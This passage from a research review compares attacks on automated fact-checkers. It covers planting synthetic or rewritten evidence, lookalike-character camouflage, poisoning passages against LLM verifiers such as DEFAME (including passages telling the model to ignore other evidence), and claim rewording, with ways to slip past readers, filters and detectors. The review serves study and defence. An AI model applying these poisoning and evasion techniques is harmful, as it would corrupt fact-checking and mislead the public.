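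The figure for camouflaging with lookalike letters, 39.6%, is close to the 42.0% for deleting the gold evidence. This suggests that camouflaging works about as well as deletion, although the 42.0% comes from a smaller set of claims.

The attacker does not need to know much about the target. The lookalike attack still reduced accuracy on supported claims to 43.1% with a retriever of a quite different design. Training the attack models on a tenth of the data changed the results by at most about 3.5 points, except for one planting method, which improved because GPT-2 wrote simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly.

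### Synthetic articles

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, had already shown that planting works without any training. They gave each claim as a headline to Grover, a language model that writes news articles, and named Wikipedia as the publisher. Grover wrote ten articles per claim, which the researchers added to the collection. In a second attack, they appended a single sentence to existing articles about the subject. They tested three verifiers on claims labelled REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO, with these accuracies:

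| Tampering | KGAT | CorefBERT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 73.1% | 75.9% |
| Synthetic articles | 29.0% | 28.6% | 51.9% |
| Synthetic articles, one sentence reaching the verifier | 34.1% | 34.8% | 60.9% |
| Appended paraphrase of the claim | 37.2% | 32.6% | 52.7% |
| Appended sentence that only resembles the claim | 42.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Appended copy of the claim | 11.9% | 4.8% | 25.2% |

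The verifiers' most serious failures are in the last two rows. For a claim about Damon Albarn's debut in 2011, one of the sentences that only resembled the claim was "Matt Coldplay's debut album was released in 202". It supports nothing, yet sentences of this kind lowered KGAT's score by 28 points. Word overlap with the claims is a likely cause. When an article contained an exact copy of the claim, two of the three verifiers almost always accepted the copy as evidence for the claim.

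In about 20% of cases, Grover copied the claim word for word into its article. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the effect, since a real attacker may not know the exact wording that a fact-checker will receive. Even if all of those claims failed only because of the copying, they would account for at most 20 of the 41.7 points that KGAT lost. The GPT-2 attack by Abdelnabi and Fritz excluded exact copies and added only two sentences, yet it was about as harmful for refuted claims, with an accuracy of 42.0% compared with 42.4% for the Grover articles. For NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, the articles were more harmful, with an accuracy of 15.5% compared with 32.2% for the GPT-2 attack.

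Planted text works because it addresses the particular claim, not simply because it crowds out genuine evidence. When Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences with random ones from Wikipedia, KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims fell by 6.6 points instead of 30.1. Adding 74 million existing news articles that shared keywords with the claims lowered the verifiers' scores by only about three points. A language model can write targeted text for any claim, however obscure.

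MLA's greater resistance came largely from its retriever, which let through fewer planted sentences. With KGAT's retriever, MLA's accuracy on refuted claims under attack fell from 71.8% to 23.4%. The researchers had to assume that page search would return their articles, because the FEVER systems look up pages through Wikipedia's own search service.

True claims again proved hard to attack. With articles generated from handwritten counterclaims, KGAT's accuracy on 100 supported claims rose from 92% to 93%. The articles, generated by Grover, sometimes supported the original claim instead of the counterclaim. Given the counterclaim that Bessie Smith was a vegetarian, Grover still mentioned singing, which matched the original claim that she sang.

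### When the claim is reworded afterwards

An attacker who plants evidence cannot control how other people will phrase the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore prepared the attacks for the original claims, then tested the system on paraphrases with the same tampered evidence. They generated the paraphrases with PEGASUS, such as "There is a person named Tilda Swinton who is a vegan" for "Tilda Swinton is a vegan". They kept only paraphrases that retained every name and received the same verdict as the original before any attack, which left 70% of the data.

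| Attack | Supported, original wording | Supported, paraphrased | Refuted, original wording | Refuted, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 92.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Lookalike letters | 41.1% | 44.8% | 51.6% | 46.6% |
| Paraphrase that omits the detail | 54.9% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 53.7% |
| Rewritten evidence, best version | not tested | not tested | 40.5% | 39.1% |
| New supporting sentences | not tested | not tested | 44.1% | 41.3% |

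Planted evidence was slightly more effective against paraphrases than against the claims it was written for. On paraphrases, camouflaging was less effective for supported claims but more effective for refuted ones. A campaign could therefore plant its evidence once and let supporters repeat the claim in their own words.

However, the paraphrases were mild. They kept all the names, and the test excluded any claim whose verdict changed from rewording alone. The vague wording that Leite and colleagues tested often removes names, and a search that misses the genuine page might also miss the planted one.

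### Systems that divide a claim into questions

Newer fact-checkers are harder to mislead with one planted passage, because they break a claim into questions and search for evidence on each. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted passage in which Connery's friends confirm the letter supports the claim as a whole, but it doesn't answer the question of who first published the story. A search on that question leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website.

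Fact2Fiction divides the claim in the same way. A language model predicts up to ten of the system's questions, gives each a false answer consistent with the others, and writes short passages to support those answers. It puts a likely search query before each passage to help the retriever find it.

The attack also uses the justification that the fact-checker publishes with its verdict. Suppose the system has refuted the claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening, because the bill lets people grow food for personal use. The planted passages then describe registration rules that severely limit growing food for personal use, which contradicts the reason for the verdict directly. The justification also indicates which questions mattered most. If the attacker can plant m passages, question k gets roughly

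m × w_k ÷ (sum of all the weights)

where w_k is the question's importance to the justification.

He et al. tested two systems of this kind, DEFAME and InFact, and a simple system that searches for the whole claim at once. They used real-world claims that each system had judged correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the verdict from SUPPORTS to REFUTES or the reverse. Each claim had an average of 823 genuine pieces of evidence, so a poisoning rate of 1% means about eight planted passages. The baseline is PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that plants passages about the claim as a whole.

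| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim into parts gave some protection against PoisonedRAG, but at the 1% rate it gave none against an attacker who also split the claim. If any wrong verdict counts as a success, Fact2Fiction's success rates at 1% were 55.8% on DEFAME and 65.3% on InFact.

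Even at a 1% poisoning rate, planted passages made up 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved and 25.4% of what InFact retrieved. The researchers added the passages directly to the evidence collected for each claim, but a real attacker would first have to get eight pages into the search results.

Published justifications helped the attacker mainly by revealing which questions to concentrate on. When He and colleagues spread the passages evenly over the questions, success at 1% fell to 34.6% on DEFAME and 33.6% on InFact, about the same as PoisonedRAG's. With eight passages and as many as ten questions, some questions would get none. When they instead ignored the justification in writing the answers, success fell by only 1.5 and 2.6 points.

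Rewording the claim after the attack weakened Fact2Fiction a little, to 39.4% on both systems. The effect was larger than it was for KGAT with planted evidence, perhaps because a reworded claim leads the system to generate different questions. The attack and all the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

### A few planted passages among genuine ones

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how little planted text is enough to change the verdict of a fact-checker that also reads reliable sources. A language model writes a false passage and tests it on a stand-in fact-checker, which is also given genuine passages that support the opposite conclusion. If the verdict does not change, the model revises the passage, up to 30 times. The loop resembles those of CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC, but it does not check that the revisions preserve the meaning.

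The best fabricated passages explain away the genuine evidence. ADMIT attacked the claim that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in *The Wolf of Wall Street* by producing a fake Reuters report that another actor had performed every scene and the studio had digitally added DiCaprio's likeness. Cast lists and reviews that name DiCaprio don't contradict this story.

Wu, Liu and colleagues used FEVER and three sets of scientific, medical and climate claims, and again counted only full reversals. When GPT-4o read ten passages per claim, one planted passage reversed between 21% and 48% of its verdicts, depending on the dataset, and five reversed between 59% and 82%. The reasoning model o1-mini was about as vulnerable on FEVER, where one planted passage reversed 50% of its verdicts, against 44% for GPT-4o, and five reversed 59%, against 63%. Passages that openly told GPT-4o which verdict to give reversed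 18% or less.

The paper's main figure, an average success rate of 86%, seems to describe an easier case for the attacker, since it is close to the results when five passages are planted and the verifier reads only five. The retriever found nearly every planted passage, so the verifier would have seen almost nothing else. When the verifier read ten passages, about half of them genuine, average success rates for different groups of models were between 65% and 80%. The attack also worked against agents that search repeatedly and reformulate their own queries, with success rates rising from 37–65% to 88–94% as the number of planted passages grew.

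These studies measure poisoning in different ways, which makes it hard to tell how quickly a system fails as the share of false evidence grows. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark that keeps the claim and its label fixed and varies the proportion of poisoned documents, so any change in accuracy must come from the evidence. The poisoned documents include invented articles, passages containing instructions to ignore everything else, and real news reports with altered names, dates or quantities. The altered reports are a modern version of the 2023 rewriting attack.

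An attacker can also tamper with the evidence that a verifier learns from. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, had a language model write five misleading sentences for each training claim. These made up 3.1% of the sentences in one collection and 7.4% in another. On a dataset with six degrees of truth, the verifier's F1 fell by up to 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148. On a dataset with three labels, it fell by 1.1% to 15.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller drops may be noise.

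All the evidence at test time was genuine, although the abstract reads as if false evidence had misled a working system. The verifier was trained on claims whose labels disagreed with some of their evidence, and it probably came to rely on evidence less, or in the wrong way. To repeat this in practice, an attacker would have to plant the false evidence before the developers collected their training data.

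## Which side succeeds more often, and at what cost

A literature search in early December 2026 found no study that ran both claim-side and evidence-side attacks on the same system with the same budget. Liu and colleagues, whose survey covers 38 claim-side attacks and 13 evidence-side ones, note that even the claim-side studies share no standard models, measures or limits on how much an attacker may change. Two of the newest benchmarks each test only one side by design. Cen and colleagues hold the evidence fixed so that retrieval errors cannot obscure the effect of rewording the claim, while Wang and colleagues, in the GPE benchmark, hold the claim fixed and vary the evidence. Comparing the two sides therefore requires converting results from separate papers to one scale.

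### The relative drop in accuracy

Most papers report a system's accuracy before and after an attack, which is enough to calculate

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

Lookalike letters in the evidence cut KGAT's accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 39.6%. The relative drop is (89.0 − 39.6) ÷ 89.0, or about 56%, so KGAT lost just over half of its correct verdicts on these claims. Qazi and colleagues apply the same formula to F1 scores to compare datasets on which their verifiers have different scores before the attack.

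The relative drop is usually a little lower than the attack success rate (ASR), because an attack can also correct some of a system's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 invented claims, the system judged 90 correctly before the attack and then misjudged 34 of them, an ASR of 37.8%. Suppose the attack also turned four of the ten original mistakes into correct verdicts. The system would then have 60 correct verdicts, and the relative drop would be (90 − 60) ÷ 90 = 33.3%. In general,

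relative drop = ASR − (mistakes corrected ÷ claims judged correctly before)

Random persuasion seems to have had this effect. Its success rates against RoBERTa on FEVER were 7.0% for false claims and 39.2% for true ones, which implies an overall ASR of about 23%, but the relative drop was only 19%. Persuasive wording tends to push RoBERTa towards "false", so it probably corrected RoBERTa on some false claims it had previously accepted.

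By this formula, the relative drop should never exceed the ASR. In Ou and colleagues' results, it exceeds the ASR on all three target systems, most clearly on LEMMA, where the drop is 22.7% and the ASR is 18.8%. This is probably because their ASR counts only rewrites that passed the validity checks, while their accuracy figures count every rewrite.

Relative drop makes losses look larger for systems that scored poorly to begin with. The worst result of Qazi and colleagues, a relative drop of 46.9%, was a loss of 13 points from an F1 of 0.280. Random persuasion lowered RoBERTa's score by 18 points, but from 94.3%, so the relative drop was only about 19%. Relative drop also doesn't account for guessing. A two-label system that guesses at random gets about half of a balanced test right, so an attack that reduced RoBERTa to guessing would produce a relative drop of 47%. For a larger drop, the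 attack would have to make RoBERTa choose the wrong label more often than chance.

### The results side by side

The first five attacks in the table change the claim, and the last four change the evidence. The figures are accuracies, except in the row for trigger words, which uses F1.

| Attack | System and data | What the attacker can use | Budget per claim | Claims scored | Before → after | Relative drop |
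|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random persuasion, Leite and colleagues | RoBERTa, FEVER, gold evidence | Nothing from the target | 1 rewrite | True and false, two labels | 94.3% → 76.4% | 19% |
| Worst-case persuasion, Leite and colleagues | RoBERTa, FEVER, gold evidence | The target's scores | 15 rewrites | True and false, two labels | 94.3% → 16.4% | 83% |
| Trigger words with similarity term, Atanasova and colleagues | RoBERTa, FEVER, gold evidence | The target's gradients | 1 added word | Supported, three labels | .938 → .702 | 25% |
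| CAMOUFLAGE, Bethany and colleagues | Perplexity, LIAR-New, web search | The target's verdicts | Up to 10 queries | True and false, two labels | 86.2% → 69.0% | 20% |
| DECEIVE-AFC, Ou and colleagues | DEFAME, MOCHEG, web search | A stand-in system | Up to 10 rounds on the stand-in | True and false, two labels | 78.7% → 53.7% | 32% |
| Lookalike letters, Abdelnabi and Fritz | KGAT, FEVER, with retrieval | A copy of the retriever and a stand-in verifier | Up to 5 edited sentences | Supported, three labels | 89.0% → 39.6% | 56% |
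| Rewritten evidence, best of 60 versions, Abdelnabi and Fritz | KGAT, FEVER, with retrieval | A copy of the retriever and a stand-in verifier | 2 added sentences | Refuted, three labels | 71.2% → 38.4% | 46% |
| Synthetic articles, Du and colleagues | KGAT, FEVER, with retrieval | Nothing from the target | 10 added articles | Refuted, three labels | 72.5% → 42.5% | 41% |
| Fact2Fiction, He and colleagues | DEFAME, AVeriTeC, fixed web collection | One verdict and its justification | About 8 added passages | Supported and refuted, four labels | 100% → 44.2% | 56% |

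In the table, the final accuracy for CAMOUFLAGE is calculated from its success rate, assuming that Perplexity still misjudged the claims it had misjudged before the attack. He et al. tested only claims that DEFAME had judged correctly, so DEFAME's accuracy before the attack is 100% by construction.

Apart from worst-case persuasion, the evidence-side attacks all cause larger drops than the claim-side ones. This may mean that attacking evidence is more effective, but differences between the experiments could explain much of the pattern.

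### Why the table is not a ranking

The choice of system alone can change a result by more than most of the gaps in the table. When Du and colleagues used the same synthetic articles against three systems, the relative drop on refuted claims was 41% for KGAT, 46% for CorefBERT and 9% for MLA. Much of MLA's resistance came from its retriever. The effect of random persuasion on FEVER varied much less, from 16% to 19% across RoBERTa, Llama and Mistral, but these three models were given gold evidence, so they could not differ in retrieval.

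Gold evidence also makes the persuasion and trigger attacks look weaker than they might be in practice. KGAT had to find its evidence, and an attacker could interfere with that search. RoBERTa received the right evidence no matter how much the rewording would have disrupted retrieval. Vague wording, which damaged retrieval most, might therefore work better against a complete system than the table shows.

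The labels distort the comparison in the same direction. A two-label verifier that is unsure about a false claim will probably answer "false", which is correct, while KGAT can answer NOT ENOUGH INFO, which counts as a mistake. The same doubt can raise the evidence-side figure and leave the persuasion figure unchanged.

The KGAT rows also show each attack on claims that suit it, whereas the persuasion rows average over true and false claims. Lookalike letters caused a relative drop in accuracy of 56% on supported claims but only 29% on refuted claims. Averaged over both, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 45.0%, a relative drop of 44%.

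Success also depends on the number of attempts. The relative drop for persuasion was 19% with a random rewrite and 83% with the most damaging of 15. For rewritten evidence, the drop was 28% with a single version, only nine points more than for persuasion, and 46% with the best of 60. Rewritten evidence gained less from four times as many versions, perhaps because Abdelnabi and Fritz chose between them with a stand-in verifier instead of the target's own scores.

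Only claim-side attackers have to preserve a label, which can make their attacks much weaker. In the trigger experiments, trigger words lowered F1 on supported claims by 94% when the search ignored meaning, but by 25% when it included the similarity term. Imperfect label checks offset some of this handicap by inflating claim-side success rates.

### What each side achieves

The totals also combine verdicts that would have different consequences. Among attacks that do not query the target, planted evidence has the strongest record of getting false claims accepted as true. The best rewritten evidence changed 46% of KGAT's correct verdicts on refuted claims, and about 98% of the changed verdicts became SUPPORTS. Du and colleagues found the same pattern with CorefBERT, where most of the changed verdicts went from REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO to SUPPORTS.

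Claim-side attacks were much less effective in this direction unless the attacker could test drafts. The evasion rate against RoBERTa was 7% with random persuasion but 65% to 76% in the worst case. CAMOUFLAGE's evasion rate was somewhere between 14% and 43% on the three newer systems.

For true claims, the order is reversed. Random persuasion had a sabotage rate of 39% against RoBERTa, while planted evidence hardly affected KGAT's verdicts. It is unclear whether newer systems share that resistance, because He and colleagues combine their results for true and false claims.

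Hiding evidence mostly keeps a model from deciding whether a claim is true or false. With lookalike letters, about 84% of KGAT's changed verdicts became NOT ENOUGH INFO. If that share also holds for refuted claims alone, KGAT accepted as true only about 5% of the false claims it had refuted before the attack. Abdelnabi and Fritz compare the weaker effects of their attacks to denial of service, in which an attacker stops a system from working without taking it over.

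The effect of a missing verdict depends on how the platform handles undecided claims. If it attaches warnings only to refuted claims, a false claim marked NOT ENOUGH INFO circulates without a warning, just as it would if the system had accepted it. If it sends undecided claims to human fact-checkers, the attack adds to their work but may not protect the claim for long.

### The one system attacked from both sides

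Planted passages did more damage than reworded claims to DEFAME, a fact-checker that plans its own web searches. DECEIVE-AFC's reworded claims produced a relative drop of 32%, while Fact2Fiction's planted passages, about eight per claim, produced a relative drop of 56%. Full reversals, from SUPPORTS to REFUTES or the other way round, made up 42 of those 56 points, so planting did more damage even when only full reversals are counted. The other 14 points came from verdicts such as "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

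The two experiments still differ in their claims, labels and sources of evidence. Ou and colleagues let DEFAME search the web, while He and colleagues gave it a fixed collection of evidence.

Part of the 56% may be noise. He and colleagues selected claims that DEFAME had judged correctly once, then ran the attacked system at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a language model's answers vary from run to run. Some verdicts would probably have changed without an attack, but the main results don't include a repeat run on clean evidence to measure how many.

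Planting's advantage also depends on how well the attacker writes the passages. He and colleagues tried simpler methods with the same number of passages:

- When they planted only the false claim itself, or a denial of a true claim, 17.8% of verdicts reversed.
- When they asked a language model for misleading evidence, without dividing the claim into questions, 24.5% reversed.

Both figures are below DECEIVE-AFC's success rate of 31.4%. A carefully reworded claim may thus do more than several planted passages of ordinary quality.

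Researchers have put lookalike letters in both claims and evidence, which allows another partial comparison. In the tests by Ou and colleagues, lookalike letters in claims caused relative drops of 9% to 11% on three systems built around large language models. Lookalike letters in evidence caused the 56% drop for KGAT. The comparison is only partial because a search algorithm chose where to put the letters in the evidence, while the edits to claims were random, and because KGAT relies on BERT, a much older model.

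One attacker uses queries or rounds of rewriting, while the other has to get pages into a collection, so their effort has no common unit. Both see diminishing returns. With eight times as many passages, the relative drop Fact2Fiction caused on DEFAME rose from 56% to 75%. On InFact, the other system that divides claims into questions, the drop rose from 65% to 75% with twice as many passages, but only to 77% with eight times as many. Ou and colleagues found that each extra round of refinement helped less while using more resources. In FEVER, where many claims depend on one or two sentences, a small edit can have a large effect. Putting lookalike letters in one evidence sentence caused about three quarters of the drop that resulted from editing five.

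### Which attacker is realistic

Ou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls the evidence when a system searches the open web, and argue that a claim-side attacker needs to control only the claim. Bethany and colleagues raise a similar objection to Du and colleagues' use of synthetic articles, which relies on access to the evidence database.

Such access has precedents. Du et al. report that a pro-nationalist bias persisted in the Croatian Wikipedia for at least ten years, and that workers at a medical device company edited articles to favour treatments that used its product. Planting may not require editing an existing page. He et al. note that AVeriTeC, the dataset they used, draws on search results from 397,491 sources, including platforms with user-written content.

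Some systems search a stored copy of Wikipedia instead of the live site, so a false edit captured in the copy can remain there after editors have removed it from the live page. Qazi and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker could insert malicious content into such copies, and into two large datasets of captioned images, for under $60 by timing edits carefully and exploiting expired web domains.

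These precedents show that people can tamper with sources, sometimes for years, but not that the automated attacks would work outside a laboratory. Abdelnabi and Fritz acknowledge that they could not measure how well their edits would survive moderation without actually making them, and that professional fact-checkers usually consult many sources besides Wikipedia. Abdelnabi and Fritz, Du and colleagues, and He and colleagues each modified a collection they controlled. None of these experiments tested whether a search engine would rank a new page highly enough for a fact-checker to read it.

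The objection is strongest against attacks that hide evidence. On the open web, an attacker would have to alter every source that reports a fact, which is hardly feasible for anything widely known. So the 56% drop for lookalike letters, one of the two largest evidence-side results in the table, is among the least likely to carry over to a system that searches the web.

It is weaker against planting, which only requires new text, and weakest for subjects on which little genuine evidence exists. The synthetic articles lowered KGAT's accuracy by 41% on refuted claims but by 77% on claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, which genuine evidence neither supported nor refuted. Du and colleagues connect this to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little competing information. Breaking news is often such a subject, and it is also where platforms most need quick automated checks.

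Claim-side attacks also depend on assumptions about access. The 83% result requires the verifier's scores, or at least up to 15 verdicts per claim. He and colleagues note that public bots on X, such as Grok, return a verdict and a justification to any user who asks, so an attacker could plausibly meet this requirement. But attackers control only the wording of their own posts, and a rewording designed to confuse the system may stop working once other people rephrase it. Planted evidence depends less on exact wording, as the paraphrase tests on KGAT, DEFAME and InFact showed.

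An attacker who alters the claim may also have to weaken its message. The vague wording that worked best against RoBERTa on FEVER states a falsehood less forcefully than a direct statement would. An attacker who plants evidence can leave the original claim unchanged.

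## How detectable the attacks are

Papers often call an attack stealthy without specifying who would miss it. At least four observers might notice an attack on a fact-checker. Readers see the claim and sometimes the evidence. An automatic filter screens text before the system judges it. The fact-checker's operator can read its justifications and its logs, and moderators, such as Wikipedia's editors, watch over the source of the evidence. An attack that one of them would miss may be obvious to another:

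| Attack | Reader | Automatic filter | Operator | Moderator of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word added to a claim | Odd first word | Little change in average scores | Odd first word in the submitted claim | Nothing to see |
| Claim rewritten by a language model | Wordy but fluent | More ordinary than the original | Relevant justification for a wrong verdict | Nothing to see |
| Lookalike or invisible characters in evidence | Nothing to see | Easy to find | Key evidence missing | An edit with no visible effect |
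| Paraphrase that omits a detail | A true sentence | Nothing unusual | Evidence that doesn't settle the claim | A lost detail in the page's history |
| Planted passage | Plausible text | Normal wording, but several similar passages | A false source for the verdict | New text that anyone can check |

Most of these entries follow from how the attacks work. Researchers have measured only a few of them.

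### What readers notice

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of readers. Its 378 participants each read ten short reviews of films and businesses in random order, five of them untouched and five each altered by one of nine attacks that replace words. They judged whether a person had written each review or a computer had altered it. The nine attacks included TextFooler, CLARE and BERT-ATTACK, which other researchers have used against fact-checkers.

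Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. They suspected even the least conspicuous attack 46.5% of the time. In the texts they suspected, they picked out 45% of the altered words. In a second task, where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%.

Unclear meaning was the best clue. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors did not arouse suspicion, but they may have misread their own table. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, and the table gives suspicion rates of 44.6% for "yes" and 73.0% for "no". If the table's "yes" and "no" are answers to the question as worded, participants were more suspicious of texts they thought ungrammatical.

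At these rates, readers' suspicions would not be a useful way to detect attacks. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 claims on a platform are adversarial. Readers would suspect about 60 of those and about 2,120 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 3% of their suspicions would be correct. Readers who had not been asked to look for alterations would presumably suspect fewer claims of both kinds.

The study covers only word replacement. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out typos and other character edits because they believed people spot them easily, but they did not test this belief. The study also predates attacks in which a language model rewrites the whole claim, which avoid the garbled meaning that let people detect the older attacks.

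The claim that readers won't notice language-model rewrites is mostly an assumption. The people who checked rewrites for CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC judged their meaning and readability but did not have to say whether a claim looked manipulated, and a coherent sentence can still seem evasive. The slogans and patriotic appeals in Leite and colleagues' experiment resemble ordinary political posts, so there is good reason to expect readers to accept them, but the experiment did not test this.

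The closest evidence comes from a different task, lie detection. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite true and invented personal accounts to change how a lie-detection classifier labelled them. Both had up to ten attempts per account and received the classifier's confidence after each. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original.

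The raters found the model's versions no less realistic than the originals. They found the human versions less realistic, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated ones. Llama made 90.6% of the invented accounts pass as true, while people did so for 52.7%. A language model can therefore change a classifier's verdict without making the text less realistic. However, the raters were judging realism and were not asked to guess whether a machine had rewritten the text.

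Readers may also be looking for the wrong signs. According to *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), people tend to look for unlikely words, while software relies on statistical patterns. The paper cites earlier work in which people recognised text by GPT-3 (2020) only about half the time.

### Why average perplexity hides odd sentences

The usual automatic measure of strange text is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict:

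perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gives word i in its context. If a short claim has ten words, each with a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10. Adding one out-of-place word with a probability of 1/10,000 nearly doubles the perplexity, to 10^(14/11), or about 18.7.

Yet the trigger words hardly changed average perplexity. Atanasova and colleagues report a mean of 11.92 for untouched FEVER claims, 12.96 with triggers from the original search, and 12.97 with triggers from the search that included similarity. Despite these small rises, the trigger is plainly out of place in a claim such as "Nobody Cyprus is a major tourist destination."

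The wide spread of the scores explains this. The standard deviation was 45.92 without triggers and 58.30 with the second set, about four times the mean. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so most claims must have low scores and a few must have very high ones. For example, 99 claims with a perplexity of 8 and one with 400 also average 11.92. If a trigger doubled the perplexity of 13 of the claims that score 8 and didn't change the rest, the mean would rise by only 1.04, about as much as in the experiment.

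The scores for individual triggers are erratic as well. The word "nothing" is on two of the lists for claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, with the same F1 and similarity score on both. Its average perplexity is 11.48 on one list and 18.07 on the other, a difference six times the rise that triggers supposedly caused. Putting "Recommend" in front of refuted claims lowered their average perplexity from 12.14 to 10.85, although a sentence like "Recommend Uganda is in Europe" makes little sense.

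Comparing each claim with its original would give a much clearer result, but a filter doesn't have the original. If an attacker reuses one trigger on many claims, though, they all start with the same unusual word, which a simple word count across posts could expose.

### Rewrites that look more ordinary than the originals

CAMOUFLAGE's rewrites move perplexity in the opposite direction. Bethany and colleagues compared the original claims with the rewrites that fooled each system:

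| | Original claims | ICL | Verifact | ClaimBuster | Perplexity (the service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity score | 207.17 | 73.06 | 101.34 | 110.56 | 88.84 |
| Length in characters | 103.29 | 159.46 | 154.68 | 132.34 | 148.34 |
| Flesch reading ease | 64.40 | 39.91 | 39.58 | 43.48 | 43.28 |

The original claims score 207 here, while FEVER claims scored about 12 in the trigger experiment, because the two teams used different claims and different language models. Bethany and colleagues used GPT-2, which predicts each word only from the words before it. Atanasova and colleagues used RoBERTa, which also uses the words after it.

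A filter for unusual text flags passages with high scores, which mean that a language model predicts the wording poorly. These rewrites score about half as high as the originals or less, because another language model wrote them and its word choices are more predictable than those of politicians and social media users. A cut-off low enough to catch the rewrites would probably flag many genuine claims too.

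Other measures do register a change. The rewrites are 28 to 54% longer than the originals, and their reading ease is about a third lower. The Flesch score falls as sentences and words get longer:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

For example, a hypothetical 17-word claim averaging 1.5 syllables per word scores about 63. A 24-word version averaging 1.67 syllables per word scores about 41, a drop close to the one CAMOUFLAGE produced. About a third of the drop comes from the extra words, and the rest comes from longer words such as "reportedly" and "potentially".

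Bethany and colleagues found that those two words, along with "might" and "some", were among the terms more characteristic of the rewrites, while words such as "says", "people" and "because" were more characteristic of the originals. A filter could therefore look for long, difficult, hedged claims with unusually predictable wording.

Such a filter would also catch honest writers. Journalists write "reportedly" when they have not confirmed something, and scientists routinely hedge. Bethany and colleagues did not measure how often the filter would raise a false alarm. They also did not compare the successful rewrites with failed ones, or with harmless paraphrases by GPT-4o, so the profile may only describe GPT-4o's prose. The figures for the originals form a single column, but each system was fooled by a different subset of claims, so some of the differences may come from which claims were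 easy to attack.

An attacker posts only the rewrite, but anyone who also had the original would see the change at once. Turning an original into its rewrite took between 70 and 86 single-character edits on average, and the originals were about 103 characters long.

### Detectors of machine-written text

A filter could instead try to detect whether a language model wrote the claim. Paraphrasing whole sentences has long been a way to evade such detectors, and *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes it as particularly effective. Newer tests suggest that it has become less reliable. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports tests of nine detectors against eleven attacks, including paraphrasing. Five of the nine were better at ranking machine-written texts above human ones after the texts were paraphrased.

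But an attacker has to get past a filter, and at the cut-off a filter would use, set to flag only 1% of unaltered human texts, all nine detectors caught fewer machine-written texts after paraphrasing. The two results are compatible because the ranking depends on all the scores, whereas the filter flags only the highest.

Character edits harmed detection far more than paraphrasing did, and they also made human writing look machine-made. In the worst case, a detector flagged 98% of altered human texts at the same cut-off. In a separate test in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a RoBERTa detector performed well on paraphrases, but its detection rate fell from 100% to 59% when lookalike characters replaced a fifth of the letters. Replacing more letters had little further effect.

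Much of this may not apply to fact-checking. The texts in the lookalike test had about 300 replaceable characters each, roughly three times the length of CAMOUFLAGE's original claims, and a shorter text gives a detector less evidence. Neither Bethany and colleagues nor Ou and colleagues ran a detector of machine-written text on their rewritten claims. Even a perfect detector could not show that a claim was an attack, because many people use language models to tidy up honest posts.

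### What the operator can learn from the justification

Ou and colleagues define stealth from the operator's point of view. Anyone inspecting a justification unrelated to the claim would see that something had gone wrong, so DECEIVE-AFC uses a language model to check that the justification is relevant to the reworded claim. Ou and colleagues argue that wrong verdicts with sensible-looking reasons are more dangerous than obvious failures. This is plausible, but no human operator took part in the experiment. Passing a relevance check is also easier than satisfying a sceptical person who opens the cited sources.

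They did compare the justification for each reworded claim with the one for its original. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. MAUVE compares two whole collections of text, and SummaC estimates whether two texts agree in meaning. Higher scores mean greater similarity on all four:

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | MAUVE | SummaC |
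|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | .470 | .257 | .385 | −.389 |
| Failed attacks | .617 | .423 | .945 | −.193 |

Ou and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that successful attacks change how the system uses evidence. But some of the difference is unavoidable, because a successful attack changes the verdict by definition, and an explanation of why a claim is true will differ from an explanation of why it is false, whatever changed the verdict.

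An operator could not use these scores directly, because computing them requires the justification for the original claim. An operator who had the original claim could run it and see that the two verdicts disagreed, without needing the scores. The published averages also come without any measure of spread, so they can't be used to set a threshold for suspicious scores, and MAUVE cannot score a single claim. The most an operator could do is reword the incoming claim and see whether the justification changes, which is a defence rather than a way to detect the attack from the original output.

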